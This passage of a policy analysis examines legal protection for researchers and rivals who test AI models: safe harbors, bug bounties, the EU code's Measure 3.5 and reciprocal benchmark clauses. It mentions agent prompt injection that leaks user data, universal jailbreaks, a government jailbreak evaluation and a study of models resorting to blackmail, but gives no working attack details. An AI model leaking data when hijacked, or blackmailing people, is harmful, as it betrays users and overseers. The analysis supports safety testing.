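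The legal promise has a similar gap. A promise not to take legal action against researchers ought to rule out a disparagement suit over their results. But the specific commitments all concern how researchers test, so a company could claim that it was suing only over what they wrote.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report also argued for a safe harbor like those that protect security testers. Klyman and colleagues urged policymakers to make it a top priority.

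### Could criminals hide behind a safe harbor?

Longpre and colleagues would base protection on what people did, which a court or reviewer could examine afterwards, because someone who wants a poison recipe can also claim to be doing research. A person who used the recipe to hurt someone would have broken the conditions and would have no protection. They took this approach from a 2022 proposal for social media research.

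This is a good answer about lawsuits, because a poisoner faces worse consequences than a contract claim, and a promise not to sue would not make the model more likely to answer. It is less convincing about account suspensions, because developers suspend accounts partly to stop misuse in progress and can't wait to see what a customer does with a poison recipe.

Suppose Model X's developer flags 10,000 accounts a month for dangerous requests, and 50 of them belong to researchers. If the developer spared everyone who claimed to be a researcher, many owners of the other 9,950 accounts would soon make the same claim. It therefore has to identify the researchers either before they start testing or when they appeal.

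Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities, nonprofits and public bodies approve researchers beforehand. They proposed starting with partners of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares computing power and data with researchers. Each partner would have its own API keys, decide which researchers could use them, and be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers using Meta's social media data.

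This would spare developers most of the work of vetting people. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that a company might choose very few partners or leave out its critics. The plan could also make employers fearful in place of some researchers, since a university might block one risky project to protect keys that a hundred other people use. It would do little for people without an institution, such as the artist Reid Southen, whose account Midjourney repeatedly suspended.

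Appeals are more open to outsiders. A company would publish its criteria for deciding appeals and the outcomes, ideally with independent review. The work should be manageable for a large developer. If 2,000 people a year appealed on the grounds that they were doing research, and each case took an hour, the appeals would occupy about one full-time employee. But researchers would have no account while they waited, and a slow decision could arrive after the developer had replaced the model.

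### Who decides what counts as good faith?

Longpre and colleagues' most important condition for a legal safe harbor was that the company should not be the only judge of a researcher's good faith. As of March 2024, Meta's and Anthropic's security policies both gave the company "final and sole discretion" on this question. Such a company can promise never to sue good-faith researchers, then decide after reading an embarrassing result that the researcher was not acting in good faith.

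Under the 2024 proposal, researchers would keep their protection if they could justify their actions in court. That is fairer, but they might have to go through a lawsuit to prove they were protected. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that safe harbors could refer to best practices from an independent body like the one that oversees company auditors in the US. A researcher could then check a method against published standards before sending any prompts. The paper also notes that developers can publish testing permissions and promises of non-retaliation on their own websites without waiting for legislation.

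### One flaw, several developers

In 2025, 34 authors from 24 organizations, including Google and Microsoft, published a broader plan, which Longpre and Appel summarized in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The group found that many researchers never report the flaws they discover, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem.

The plan includes a standard AI flaw report, which would list the system, when the flaw appeared, how to reproduce it and which policies it violates. For harmful output, the report would also include how often it occurs. A report that a prompt produced bomb-making instructions in 46 of 100 attempts is much more useful than a screenshot of one bad answer, which might be a rare accident.

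The paper also recommends that developers widen their disclosure programs from security to safety and trustworthiness, and let people stay anonymous while they report and answer the company's questions. Its safe harbor sets a stricter test for lawsuits, under which a company would promise not to take legal action without evidence that the researcher had broken its rules. This should help a researcher who has kept careful records, because suspicion of bad faith alone would not be enough.

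One proposal is to create a Disclosure Coordination Center for flaws that affect several developers. A researcher would file one report, and the center would send it to every affected company and anyone else who needed to act. The center would also set a publication period and help handle requests for more time, which should make it harder for the slowest company to delay publication.

One part of this plan, systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, now exists. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 of these systems in *FLARE-AI* and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

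Working with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, the team then built a form with six required fields that can send one report to several developers, security coordinators and incident databases. People who don't want the system to store or send anything can download the report and deliver it themselves. The form saves much duplicated work, but a company that receives a report may still be able to sue the person who filed it, depending on the company's own policy.

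### What developers offer now

After reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor, which had covered only security, to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed the extension but found its scope ambiguous. The extension is also hard to reconcile with the ban on unsolicited safety testing in OpenAI's current usage policies.

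OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty specifies several kinds of unsafe behavior that the company wants reported (OpenAI, 2026). Most involve *agents*, AI systems that take actions such as browsing websites or sending messages. In one kind of attack, text planted by an outsider takes over a user's agent and makes it leak the user's data. The attack must work at least half the time to qualify, which excludes less reliable attacks that could still harm many people if a criminal tried them on thousands.

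The program excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may still reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and OpenAI can take a specific step to fix them. The university would struggle to meet the second condition, because failing on 12% of harmful prompts has no single fix.

OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks in private programs. It turned a biology bounty for GPT-5.5 into a continuing private program and doubled the top reward to $50,000. To win it, a tester must find a universal jailbreak that defeats the company's biosafety challenge. The program invites selected testers to do what OpenAI's usage policies otherwise forbid.

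OpenAI's bounties have also restricted publication. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that OpenAI's first bug bounty initially required researchers to keep flaws confidential until the company authorized their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, called the rule "shortsighted" in an interview with Culafi. She argued that the public should also know about flaws OpenAI chose not to fix.

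Anthropic's disclosure policy is about security. According to CyberScoop, it defines good-faith research as testing for "the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and Anthropic expects researchers to do only the minimum needed to show that one exists. That rule is sensible for someone who has broken into a database, because one record is enough to prove the vulnerability and copying a million would be theft. It works badly for measuring unsafe behavior, because one harmful answer shows only that Model Y can fail, and the university needs 1,000 prompts to show that it fails 3% of the time.

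Google's reward program for AI vulnerabilities distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack and accepts reports of three as security flaws, according to Longpre and colleagues' 2026 comparison. Reports of output that violates Google's content rules go through separate channels, so a chatbot's ordinary harmful answers mostly fall outside the program.

In March 2024 Meta's safe harbor covered only security research, and Meta alone decided who qualified. The 2026 comparison included neither Meta nor xAI. xAI has made at least one relevant commitment by signing the safety chapter of the EU code.

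### HackerOne's standard text

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor that its customers can adopt. Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company treats good-faith AI research as authorized and grants it a limited exemption from conflicting terms of service and usage policies. The company promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will, on request, make known that the research was in good faith, provided it has the information.

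The text covers tests for a flaw, a vulnerability or an "unintended outcome". Including unintended outcomes is its main improvement on safe harbors written for security. A poison recipe from a model that ought to refuse is clearly an unintended outcome, so the university's 120 failures should be covered. A poor comparative score is less clearly covered, because a model that is worse at mathematics than its competitor may be working as intended.

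To be protected, researchers must report their work to the company while its program is active, so the university would have to send its findings to Model X's developer as well as publish them. The statement doesn't mention publication or account closures. The exemption from the terms removes one reason for closing an account, but it doesn't limit any right the company has to close accounts for other reasons.

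The statement also gives examples of conduct that may not count as good faith, including withholding findings unless the company pays, taking sensitive data, and copying or reverse engineering a system to create a competing product. The last example is mainly a problem for rival developers.

Companies must opt in to HackerOne's safe harbor for AI testing. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs, but only recommends the AI version. Adopting the AI version does not change which systems people may test, so a company could display the badge and still exclude its chatbot from testing.

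A company might also adopt the safe harbor text and later want to withdraw it. Only HackerOne's staff can switch off the safe harbor once a customer has enabled it, and HackerOne advises companies not to withdraw protection retroactively. Under that guidance, research that the university finished and reported in March would stay protected if the company left the program in April. A US court might also hold the company to its promise if the university had reasonably relied on it, but that argument is too uncertain to plan a project around.

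Under the same guidance, a company should not decide by itself whether research was in good faith. If the two sides can't agree, they should look to best practices and standards. But HackerOne wrote this advice for security research, and the AI statement only tells researchers to ask the company before doing anything doubtful. Best practices are also much less settled in AI, where Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagree about basic matters such as whether to publish prompts.

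HackerOne's launch announcement named no company that had adopted the AI safe harbor. It named Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, which some readers may have taken as a sign of adoption. Researchers can check whether a company has adopted the safe harbor by looking for the badge on its program page. OpenAI runs its bug bounty through a competitor, Bugcrowd, but could publish the same promise itself.

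### Prosecutors and other companies

Longpre and colleagues pointed out that their legal safe harbor would protect researchers from civil claims but not from prosecution. The company's authorization would weaken a federal hacking charge, but it would not protect researchers where the output itself is illegal. In some places it is a crime to make a model generate certain images, whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments address this gap through legislation or a prosecution policy like the one the Justice Department adopted for security research in 2022.

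Child sexual abuse material is the most dangerous subject for testers, because someone who attaches the evidence to a report may be distributing illegal images. Of the 12 reporting systems in the 2026 comparison, only the AI Incident Database gave any guidance on this. The new FLARE-AI form also gives guidance.

A developer's promise also does not bind other companies. If the university tests Model X through a bank's chatbot, the bank could still object to someone sending harmful prompts to its customer service system. HackerOne's statement expressly excludes research on other companies' systems.

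The security program at GitHub, which hosts software projects, partly protects researchers whose reports affect other companies. GitHub may share the substance of a report with another affected company, but only after that company promises not to take legal action against the researcher. It reveals the researcher's identity only with written permission. An AI developer could offer testers the same terms, but a company that refused to make the promise would not get the warning, and its customers would bear the risk.

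### Measure 3.5 of the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as a model helping people build biological weapons or escaping human control. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply. The European Commission published the code on July 10, 2025, and has since confirmed that it is adequate for that purpose, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

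Measure 3.5 of the safety chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that sign to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the model version on the market that is most capable with respect to the systemic risk. They must also provide any written reasoning the model produces and the version with the fewest safeguards. A model is exempt if it qualifies as similarly safe as, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment. Companies may not train their models on the evaluators' prompts or the resulting answers without permission, which helps keep the test useful for the next model.

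Signatories also promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing their findings. The measure does not define technical retaliation, but closing an account would surely count, and so would secretly giving a critic a weaker model. The promise holds as long as the evaluators meet five conditions:

1. They do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the company has expressly permitted it.
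2. They do not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in violation of EU law. If they do access such data, they collect only what is necessary, do not pass it on, and delete it as soon as the law allows.
3. They do not deliberately use their access to do anything that seriously endangers the public.
4. They do not use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others in the supply chain. Publishing under an agreed policy and timetable does not count as a threat.
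5. They follow the company's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

The first three conditions forbid only intentional acts, so an evaluator who crashes a server by accident is still protected. None of the five makes protection depend on the company approving of the evaluator's motives, and no clause lets the company alone decide whether the evaluator acted in good faith.

The fifth condition could have let companies impose any delay they liked, so the measure bars their procedures from delaying or blocking publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. That is about six weeks, compared with 90 days in the 2024 proposal. A longer delay is allowed if it is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

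The exception sets no maximum delay, and the measure does not specify who decides whether the exception applies. A working jailbreak for nerve agents might justify a longer delay, but a failure rate could hardly justify one.

A cross-model evaluation involves two such periods, one for each developer. If the university notifies Model X's developer on March 1 and Model Y's developer on March 15, Model Y's developer could hold back its part of the results two weeks longer, so the university should notify both on the same day. If Model X's developer then claimed the exception, the university could still publish Model Y's 3%, but not the comparison.

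| | 2024 proposal | HackerOne's statement | Measure 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Anyone who follows the rules | Anyone who reports good-faith research to an adopter | Independent external evaluators |
| Lawsuits over testing | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Account closures | Reasonable efforts to avoid them, and appeals | Not mentioned | Ruled out as retaliation |
| Publication | Vulnerability details wait, usually 90 days | Not mentioned | Protected, after at most 30 business days unless the exception applies |

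### Whom does the measure protect?

Measure 3.5 offers the strongest protection for publication of the three, but it may apply to very few people. Its ban on retaliation covers "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means evaluators the company has given access under the same measure. Companies choose these evaluators from applicants, using "suitable criteria" that they must publish but write themselves. Nobody has defined an adequate number of evaluators.

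Suppose 200 teams apply to test Model X and its developer accepts five. Those five can publish harsh findings without losing their accounts. If the university is among the other 195 and tests Model X through an ordinary account, the measure probably doesn't protect it. The university could argue that every measure in the code should be interpreted in light of the code's aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and that retaliation against any serious tester would hinder that aim, but relying on this argument would be risky.

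A company that dislikes a selected evaluator's report could choose different evaluators for its next model. This might well be retaliation, but the evaluator would have to show that the company dropped it because of the report, and a company with 200 applicants can easily give another reason.

The subject of the test also matters, because the code gives evaluators access so that companies can learn about systemic risks. Testing a model with prompts about nerve agents fits that purpose, but studying how often Model X invents court cases probably doesn't, and researchers proposing that study would have trouble being selected as evaluators.

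By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and DeepSeek were not on the Commission's list. Measure 3.5 affects fewer companies than signed the code, because the safety chapter is relevant only to companies with the most advanced models. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules on systemic risk.

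### What can the Commission enforce?

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* states that enforcement begins in 2027 for models already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025.

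The Commission enforces the Act, and the code is only one way of complying with it. If a signatory closed an evaluator's account after a critical paper, the Commission could ask how the company was still meeting its legal duty to assess systemic risk. A single closure might not breach the Act, but a pattern of removing critical evaluators would be much harder to defend, because the company would be cutting off information it is expected to gather under the Act.

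The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that have not signed must show compliance by other means. Meta could therefore satisfy the Act without making the same promise to evaluators, if it assessed and reduced the risks adequately in another way.

Measure 3.5 offers evaluators no compensation and sets no deadline for the Commission to respond to a complaint. An investigation would probably take too long to help an evaluator who loses access a week before a conference. Much will depend on the staff of the AI Office, which handles these rules within the Commission. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that existing staff constantly faced urgent deadlines.

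## Which rules would protect a rival's findings too?

Most proposals to protect AI testers leave out competitors. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) asked Congress to protect independent researchers, especially those at universities. The 34-author plan for reporting AI flaws has the same focus. Johnson, policy director at the Knight Institute, summarized it as a call to invest in the needs of "third-party independent researchers". Measure 3.5 of the EU code also protects only independent evaluators.

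Leaving rivals out is understandable, because a rival developer has the skill to find a real flaw and a reason to exaggerate it. A rule that protected rivals unconditionally would protect misleading marketing. But excluding them also leaves useful research unprotected. Google's Project Zero has found many serious flaws in competitors' software, and Anthropic's blackmail study is one of the better-known comparisons of AI models.

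### Reciprocal benchmark clauses

Cloud computing companies already have a contract clause that can protect a competitor's findings. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure sell computing power and access to AI models, both their own and other companies'. The AWS service terms, updated on May 11 (AWS, 2026), let customers run comparative tests of its services and publish the results without asking permission. In return, customers must disclose everything needed to replicate the test, and must let AWS test their own products and publish the results. AWS gets this right even if the customer's own terms include a DeWitt clause forbidding benchmarking.

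Google Cloud's *Service Specific Terms* contain a similar bargain. In June 2023, they also required customers to get Google Cloud's written consent before publishing, which gave it a veto over bad results (Google Cloud, 2023). Google Cloud has since dropped that requirement. The current terms are stricter in another way, since customers may not have a third party run the tests.

Google's clause has a large exception for some of its main competitors. Anyone testing its services on behalf of a "hyperscale public cloud provider" (one of the largest cloud companies) needs Google's written consent. Amazon and Microsoft would presumably need that consent to compare their own models with Google's Gemini. Google also still bars customers from publishing performance tests of two network security products, Cloud NGFW Enterprise and Cloud IDS.

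Microsoft's Azure service terms in force in April 2026 contain no benchmark clause. Its wider terms for online services reportedly require customers that offer a competing service to waive their own restrictions on benchmarking.

### Do these clauses cover AI models?

The AWS clause should cover Amazon's own Nova models, which AWS lists among its generative AI services. It does not cover other companies' models that AWS sells through Bedrock, its platform for AI models, because AWS classifies them as "Third-Party Content", which its customer agreement excludes from the definition of services. Customers who use these models accept separate terms for them. AWS also sells Claude Platform on AWS, which falls under Anthropic's Commercial Terms and Usage Policy.

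Google and Microsoft have similar arrangements. Google Cloud's benchmark clause probably covers Gemini, but models that Google offers under a separate license have their own terms. Microsoft applies the outside developer's license to any third-party model in its catalog. A laboratory therefore can't avoid a developer's rules by buying access to the model through a cloud company. The developer may also learn of the laboratory's use, because AWS may tell developers about customers' use of their models, though not what the customers typed.

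Buying access to a model through a cloud company can even add a restriction. The AWS customer agreement forbids public communications about a customer's use of AWS services. For tests of Amazon's own models, the benchmark clause overrides this ban because it is in the service terms, which take priority. But someone who tests another company's model on Bedrock can't rely on that clause, so a methods section that mentions Bedrock might technically break the ban. AWS probably only wants to stop customers from advertising the relationship.

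Even for the cloud companies' own models, other rules narrow the permission to benchmark:

- AWS treats customers' observations about preview products as its own confidential information. A rival that tests a preview model can't publish the results under the benchmark clause.
- Google forbids customers to use its AI services to develop a competing product, and may suspend an account immediately if it suspects this. It also applies its general policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, so permission to benchmark Gemini does not clearly include permission to send it 1,000 harmful prompts.
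- When Gemini answers with the help of Google Search, customers may not "analyze" or "otherwise learn from" those answers. Taken literally, this rules out measuring how often the cited web pages fail to support what Gemini wrote.
- Microsoft requires customers to register before using certain models with modified guardrails, and to keep to the purposes on their registration form. In 2024, its acceptable use policy also forbade deliberately evading restrictions in a system prompt, according to Microsoft.

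### Could reciprocity work for safety tests?

These clauses suit tests of speed and cost better than tests of harmful output, because AWS and Google both require the published report to contain everything needed to replicate the test. Publishing the queries from a database benchmark is harmless, but 1,000 prompts that include working jailbreaks might endanger people. Model Y's developer could not withhold the dangerous prompts and still comply. A version written for AI safety could let testers give those prompts privately to the other developer and a neutral body.

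The reciprocal right would be valuable. Suppose Model Y's developer writes 500 prompts, on which Model X fails 60 times and Model Y 15 times. Model X's developer then writes another 500, on which Model X fails 15 times and Model Y 50 times. Over all 1,000 prompts, Model X fails 7.5% of the time and Model Y 6.5%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Either test alone would mislead customers, but together they show that each model has weaknesses its own maker did not look for.

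A reciprocal testing right places no burden on the university, which has no model to test. It could deter a start-up, because a company with hundreds of engineers can respond to one unfavorable test with twenty of its own. Under the AWS clause, a customer that runs a benchmark gives AWS the right to test the customer's products, even if the customer never publishes the results. A fairer clause would apply only after publication and would hold both companies to the same rules on methods.

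### A research-use addendum

Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum to AI companies' terms of service. It would expressly permit genuine research, including work on sensitive topics, with appropriate ethical oversight. They suggest modeling it on academic licenses for commercial software and datasets. If every developer adopted the same text, a laboratory comparing five companies' models would have only one set of research permissions to learn.

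The addendum would remove the barrier that matters most to the university, the ban on sending harmful prompts. The university could still have trouble meeting the requirement for ethical oversight. US ethics boards mainly review research on people, and a board might decide that sending prompts to a model is outside its role, which would leave the university with no approval to show the developer. The addendum should therefore accept other kinds of review, such as a check by a university security office that the laboratory will store dangerous answers safely.

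A rival would probably not qualify under an addendum based on academic licenses. Davidson and colleagues recognize that current terms can obstruct companies that want to benchmark against other developers' models, but they do not specify whether their proposal would cover commercial research. A developer willing to include rivals could require them to publish their results and to keep its model's answers away from the staff who train their own models.

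Without rules on funding and data, the addendum would be easy to abuse. Model Y's developer could pay a university to run the test, then collect 1,000 of Model X's answers for training. The university should have to disclose who paid for the work and promise not to pass on the transcripts for training. The sponsor could still learn Model X's failure rate from the published paper.

### A law against publication bans

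The Consumer Review Fairness Act already voids review bans in standard contracts with individuals. Congress could extend it to companies and universities by replacing "individual" with "person", which normally includes organizations in federal law. Google could then no longer enforce its publication ban on the two security products against business customers, and database companies could no longer enforce their DeWitt clauses.

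The change would help AI testers less, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict testing rather than publication. To help Model Y's developer, a law would also have to override contract terms that forbid testing a model in order to publish an assessment. Legislators would probably have to limit that override, since developers need to stop people who falsely claim to be testing. They could restrict it to testers who register beforehand or follow published safety rules.

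Congress could also do harm by simply extending the existing Act to businesses. The Act voids terms that restrict reviews, and a requirement to publish replication details is arguably such a restriction. A competitor might then be free to publish a failure rate without explaining how it was measured. The law should let companies require disclosure of methods but forbid them to require approval of the results.

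The EU's Data Act is a partial precedent for protecting businesses from one another's standard terms. Since September 2025, it has made certain unfair terms unenforceable when one company imposes them on another. The rule concerns terms about access to data and its use, so it probably would not apply to a ban on publishing a test score. But it shows that legislators will sometimes treat a business as the weaker party to a contract.

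No law of this kind would stop Model X's developer from closing a rival's account. A separate rule against retaliation could help, but the developer could usually cite its ban on competing uses as the reason for the closure.

### Conditions for publishing about a competitor

A rival could instead earn protection by publishing in a way that exposes its own choices. Model X's developer might promise not to sue a competitor over a test, or close its account, if the competitor:

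1. publishes its methods, grading rules, model versions and prompts, and deposits any dangerous prompts with a neutral body;
2. runs the same test on its own models and publishes those results too;
3. gives the other developer five working days' notice;
4. prints that developer's reply beside the results.

In return, Model X's developer would give up any right to block or edit the report. Organizations have tried most of these conditions separately. CERT/CC publishes software makers' statements about flaws, Anthropic included Claude in its blackmail study, and OpenAI published a response on the same day that Anthropic published findings about OpenAI's models.

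A rival that includes its own model in a test proves little if it trained that model on the test. As a safeguard, it could fix the prompts in advance by publishing a *hash*, a short code calculated from the file of prompts, before training its next model. Anyone who later received the file could recalculate the code and see whether any prompt had changed. The hash would prove that the list existed by the date it was published, but not that the model had never seen it. The rival could address that by testing a version of its model released before it wrote the prompts.

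A rival could also run many tests and publish only the result that favors it most. Suppose Models X and Y are equally safe, and Model Y's developer runs 20 separate, fair comparisons. At the usual 95% confidence level, there is about a 40% chance that Model X will look significantly worse in at least one of them by chance alone. Medical researchers register clinical trials before starting them to prevent this kind of selective reporting. AI developers could likewise register each comparison in advance and report every result.

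Model X's developer could abuse the notice period by using the five days to block the exact prompts it had received, then announcing that the findings were out of date. To guard against this, the rival could hold back 200 of the 1,000 prompts until publication and run the whole test again. If Model X now failed on 1% of the prompts its developer had seen and still failed on 12% of the others, readers would know that the developer had blocked specific prompts without fixing the underlying problem.

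False advertising law would still apply to a rival that met all these conditions, but the rival would have the records it needs to defend an accurate claim.

### Neutral publishers

A rival could also give its prompts to a neutral tester that sells no model. The tester would add prompts from other developers, run all the models from its own accounts and publish the results, whichever model did best. Google's terms bar customers from letting a third party do their benchmarking, so the tester would have to be the customer. Model Y's developer would lose control of the result but gain a much more believable finding if its model did well.

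Government institutes are obvious candidates to publish adverse findings about AI models. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones and named them all. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation because it downloaded the company's models and ran them on its own computers.

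The gap was far too large to dismiss, but CAISI is not neutral between American and Chinese companies. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration instructed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for Communist Party propaganda and censorship. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. If Model X were Chinese and Model Y American, customers would have good reason to want a second test from another country.

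The UK institute was more cautious in May 2024, when it withheld the names of five vulnerable models. Six months later, it and CAISI's predecessor published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The US testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Government institutes can therefore publish adverse findings about a named American model, even when they work with its developer. But reporting on one company's model is less awkward for an institute than ranking several companies that all give it early access.

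Industry bodies can publish rankings too. In December 2024 MLCommons, a consortium that runs benchmarks for the computing industry, released safety grades for named models from several developers. It kept the grading prompts secret so that developers could not train on them. Its members include AI developers, so readers have to trust its common rules more than its independence. MLCommons also graded each model relative to a reference standard, which is less informative than giving a plain failure rate.

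A neutral publisher can still serve one company's interests. The sponsor might submit only prompts that its own model handles well, or cancel the work after seeing early results. The tester should accept prompts from every developer and commit to publishing the results before testing begins. It should also stay out of the sponsor's marketing to avoid sharing liability for it.

In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund AI evaluators and assign auditors to audits. A similar body could assign testers to comparisons, so Model Y's developer could not choose the laboratory most likely to agree with it.

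### The invented test under each remedy

The table assumes that both developers' ordinary terms forbid harmful prompts, and that each remedy applies alone.

| Remedy | The university | Model Y's developer | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal benchmark clause | May publish 12% and 3%, but still needs permission for the prompts | The same, and must let Model X's developer test Model Y | The clause may require publication of dangerous prompts |
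| Research-use addendum | May send all 1,000 prompts to both models | Probably does not qualify | A sponsor may use a university to collect training data |
| Law voiding publication bans for businesses | May publish, even if it signed as an institution | May publish on the same terms | Either developer can still forbid the test or close the account |
| Publication conditions | Could use them, though some make little sense for a tester with no model | May test Model X and publish both rates after five days, with a reply | Model X's developer has to offer the promise first |
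| Neutral publisher | Could be the tester | Hands over its prompts and accepts whatever the tester finds | The tester needs both developers' permission |

Model Y's developer gains most from the publication conditions, because they cover testing, lawsuits and account closures. They are also the remedy that Model X's developer has the least reason to adopt voluntarily, unless it expects to publish tests of Model Y. Klyman and colleagues reported that several companies had indicated they would not change their policies on outside research until the government required it.

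### Bills and official proposals

Recent European rules on research access tend to exclude competitors. The EU's Digital Services Act has let approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines since October 2025, but they must be independent of commercial interests. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create a similar system for independent research into online safety. Neither law gives an AI developer a right to test a rival's model and publish the results.

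In March 2025, Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, reintroduced a UK bill that would have gone further on access. It would have required businesses that develop or use AI to let accredited independent auditors examine their systems. A rival developer could hardly have qualified as an independent auditor, and the bill did not become law before the parliamentary session ended in 2026.

In the US, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing program, which would report the results to the developer. The program could become a neutral tester, but the bill would not give competitors or anyone else a right to publish their own findings.

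Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report AI security flaws or legal violations to the authorities or within their company. A confidentiality agreement could not waive that protection. The bill might protect an evaluator working as a contractor who reports a problem in one of these ways, but not one who publishes a failure rate.

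An older bill, the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, comes closer to protecting testers. Section 9 would create a safe harbor for research on social media. Klyman and colleagues warned in 2024 that it probably would not cover AI services such as OpenAI's API, and asked Congress to include them. They also drafted text to extend the Defense Department's AI bug bounty from security flaws to unsafe behavior. Even with both changes, a rival could rely on the safe harbor only if Congress defined good-faith research by how testers work and publish rather than by who employs them. Any bill the current Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
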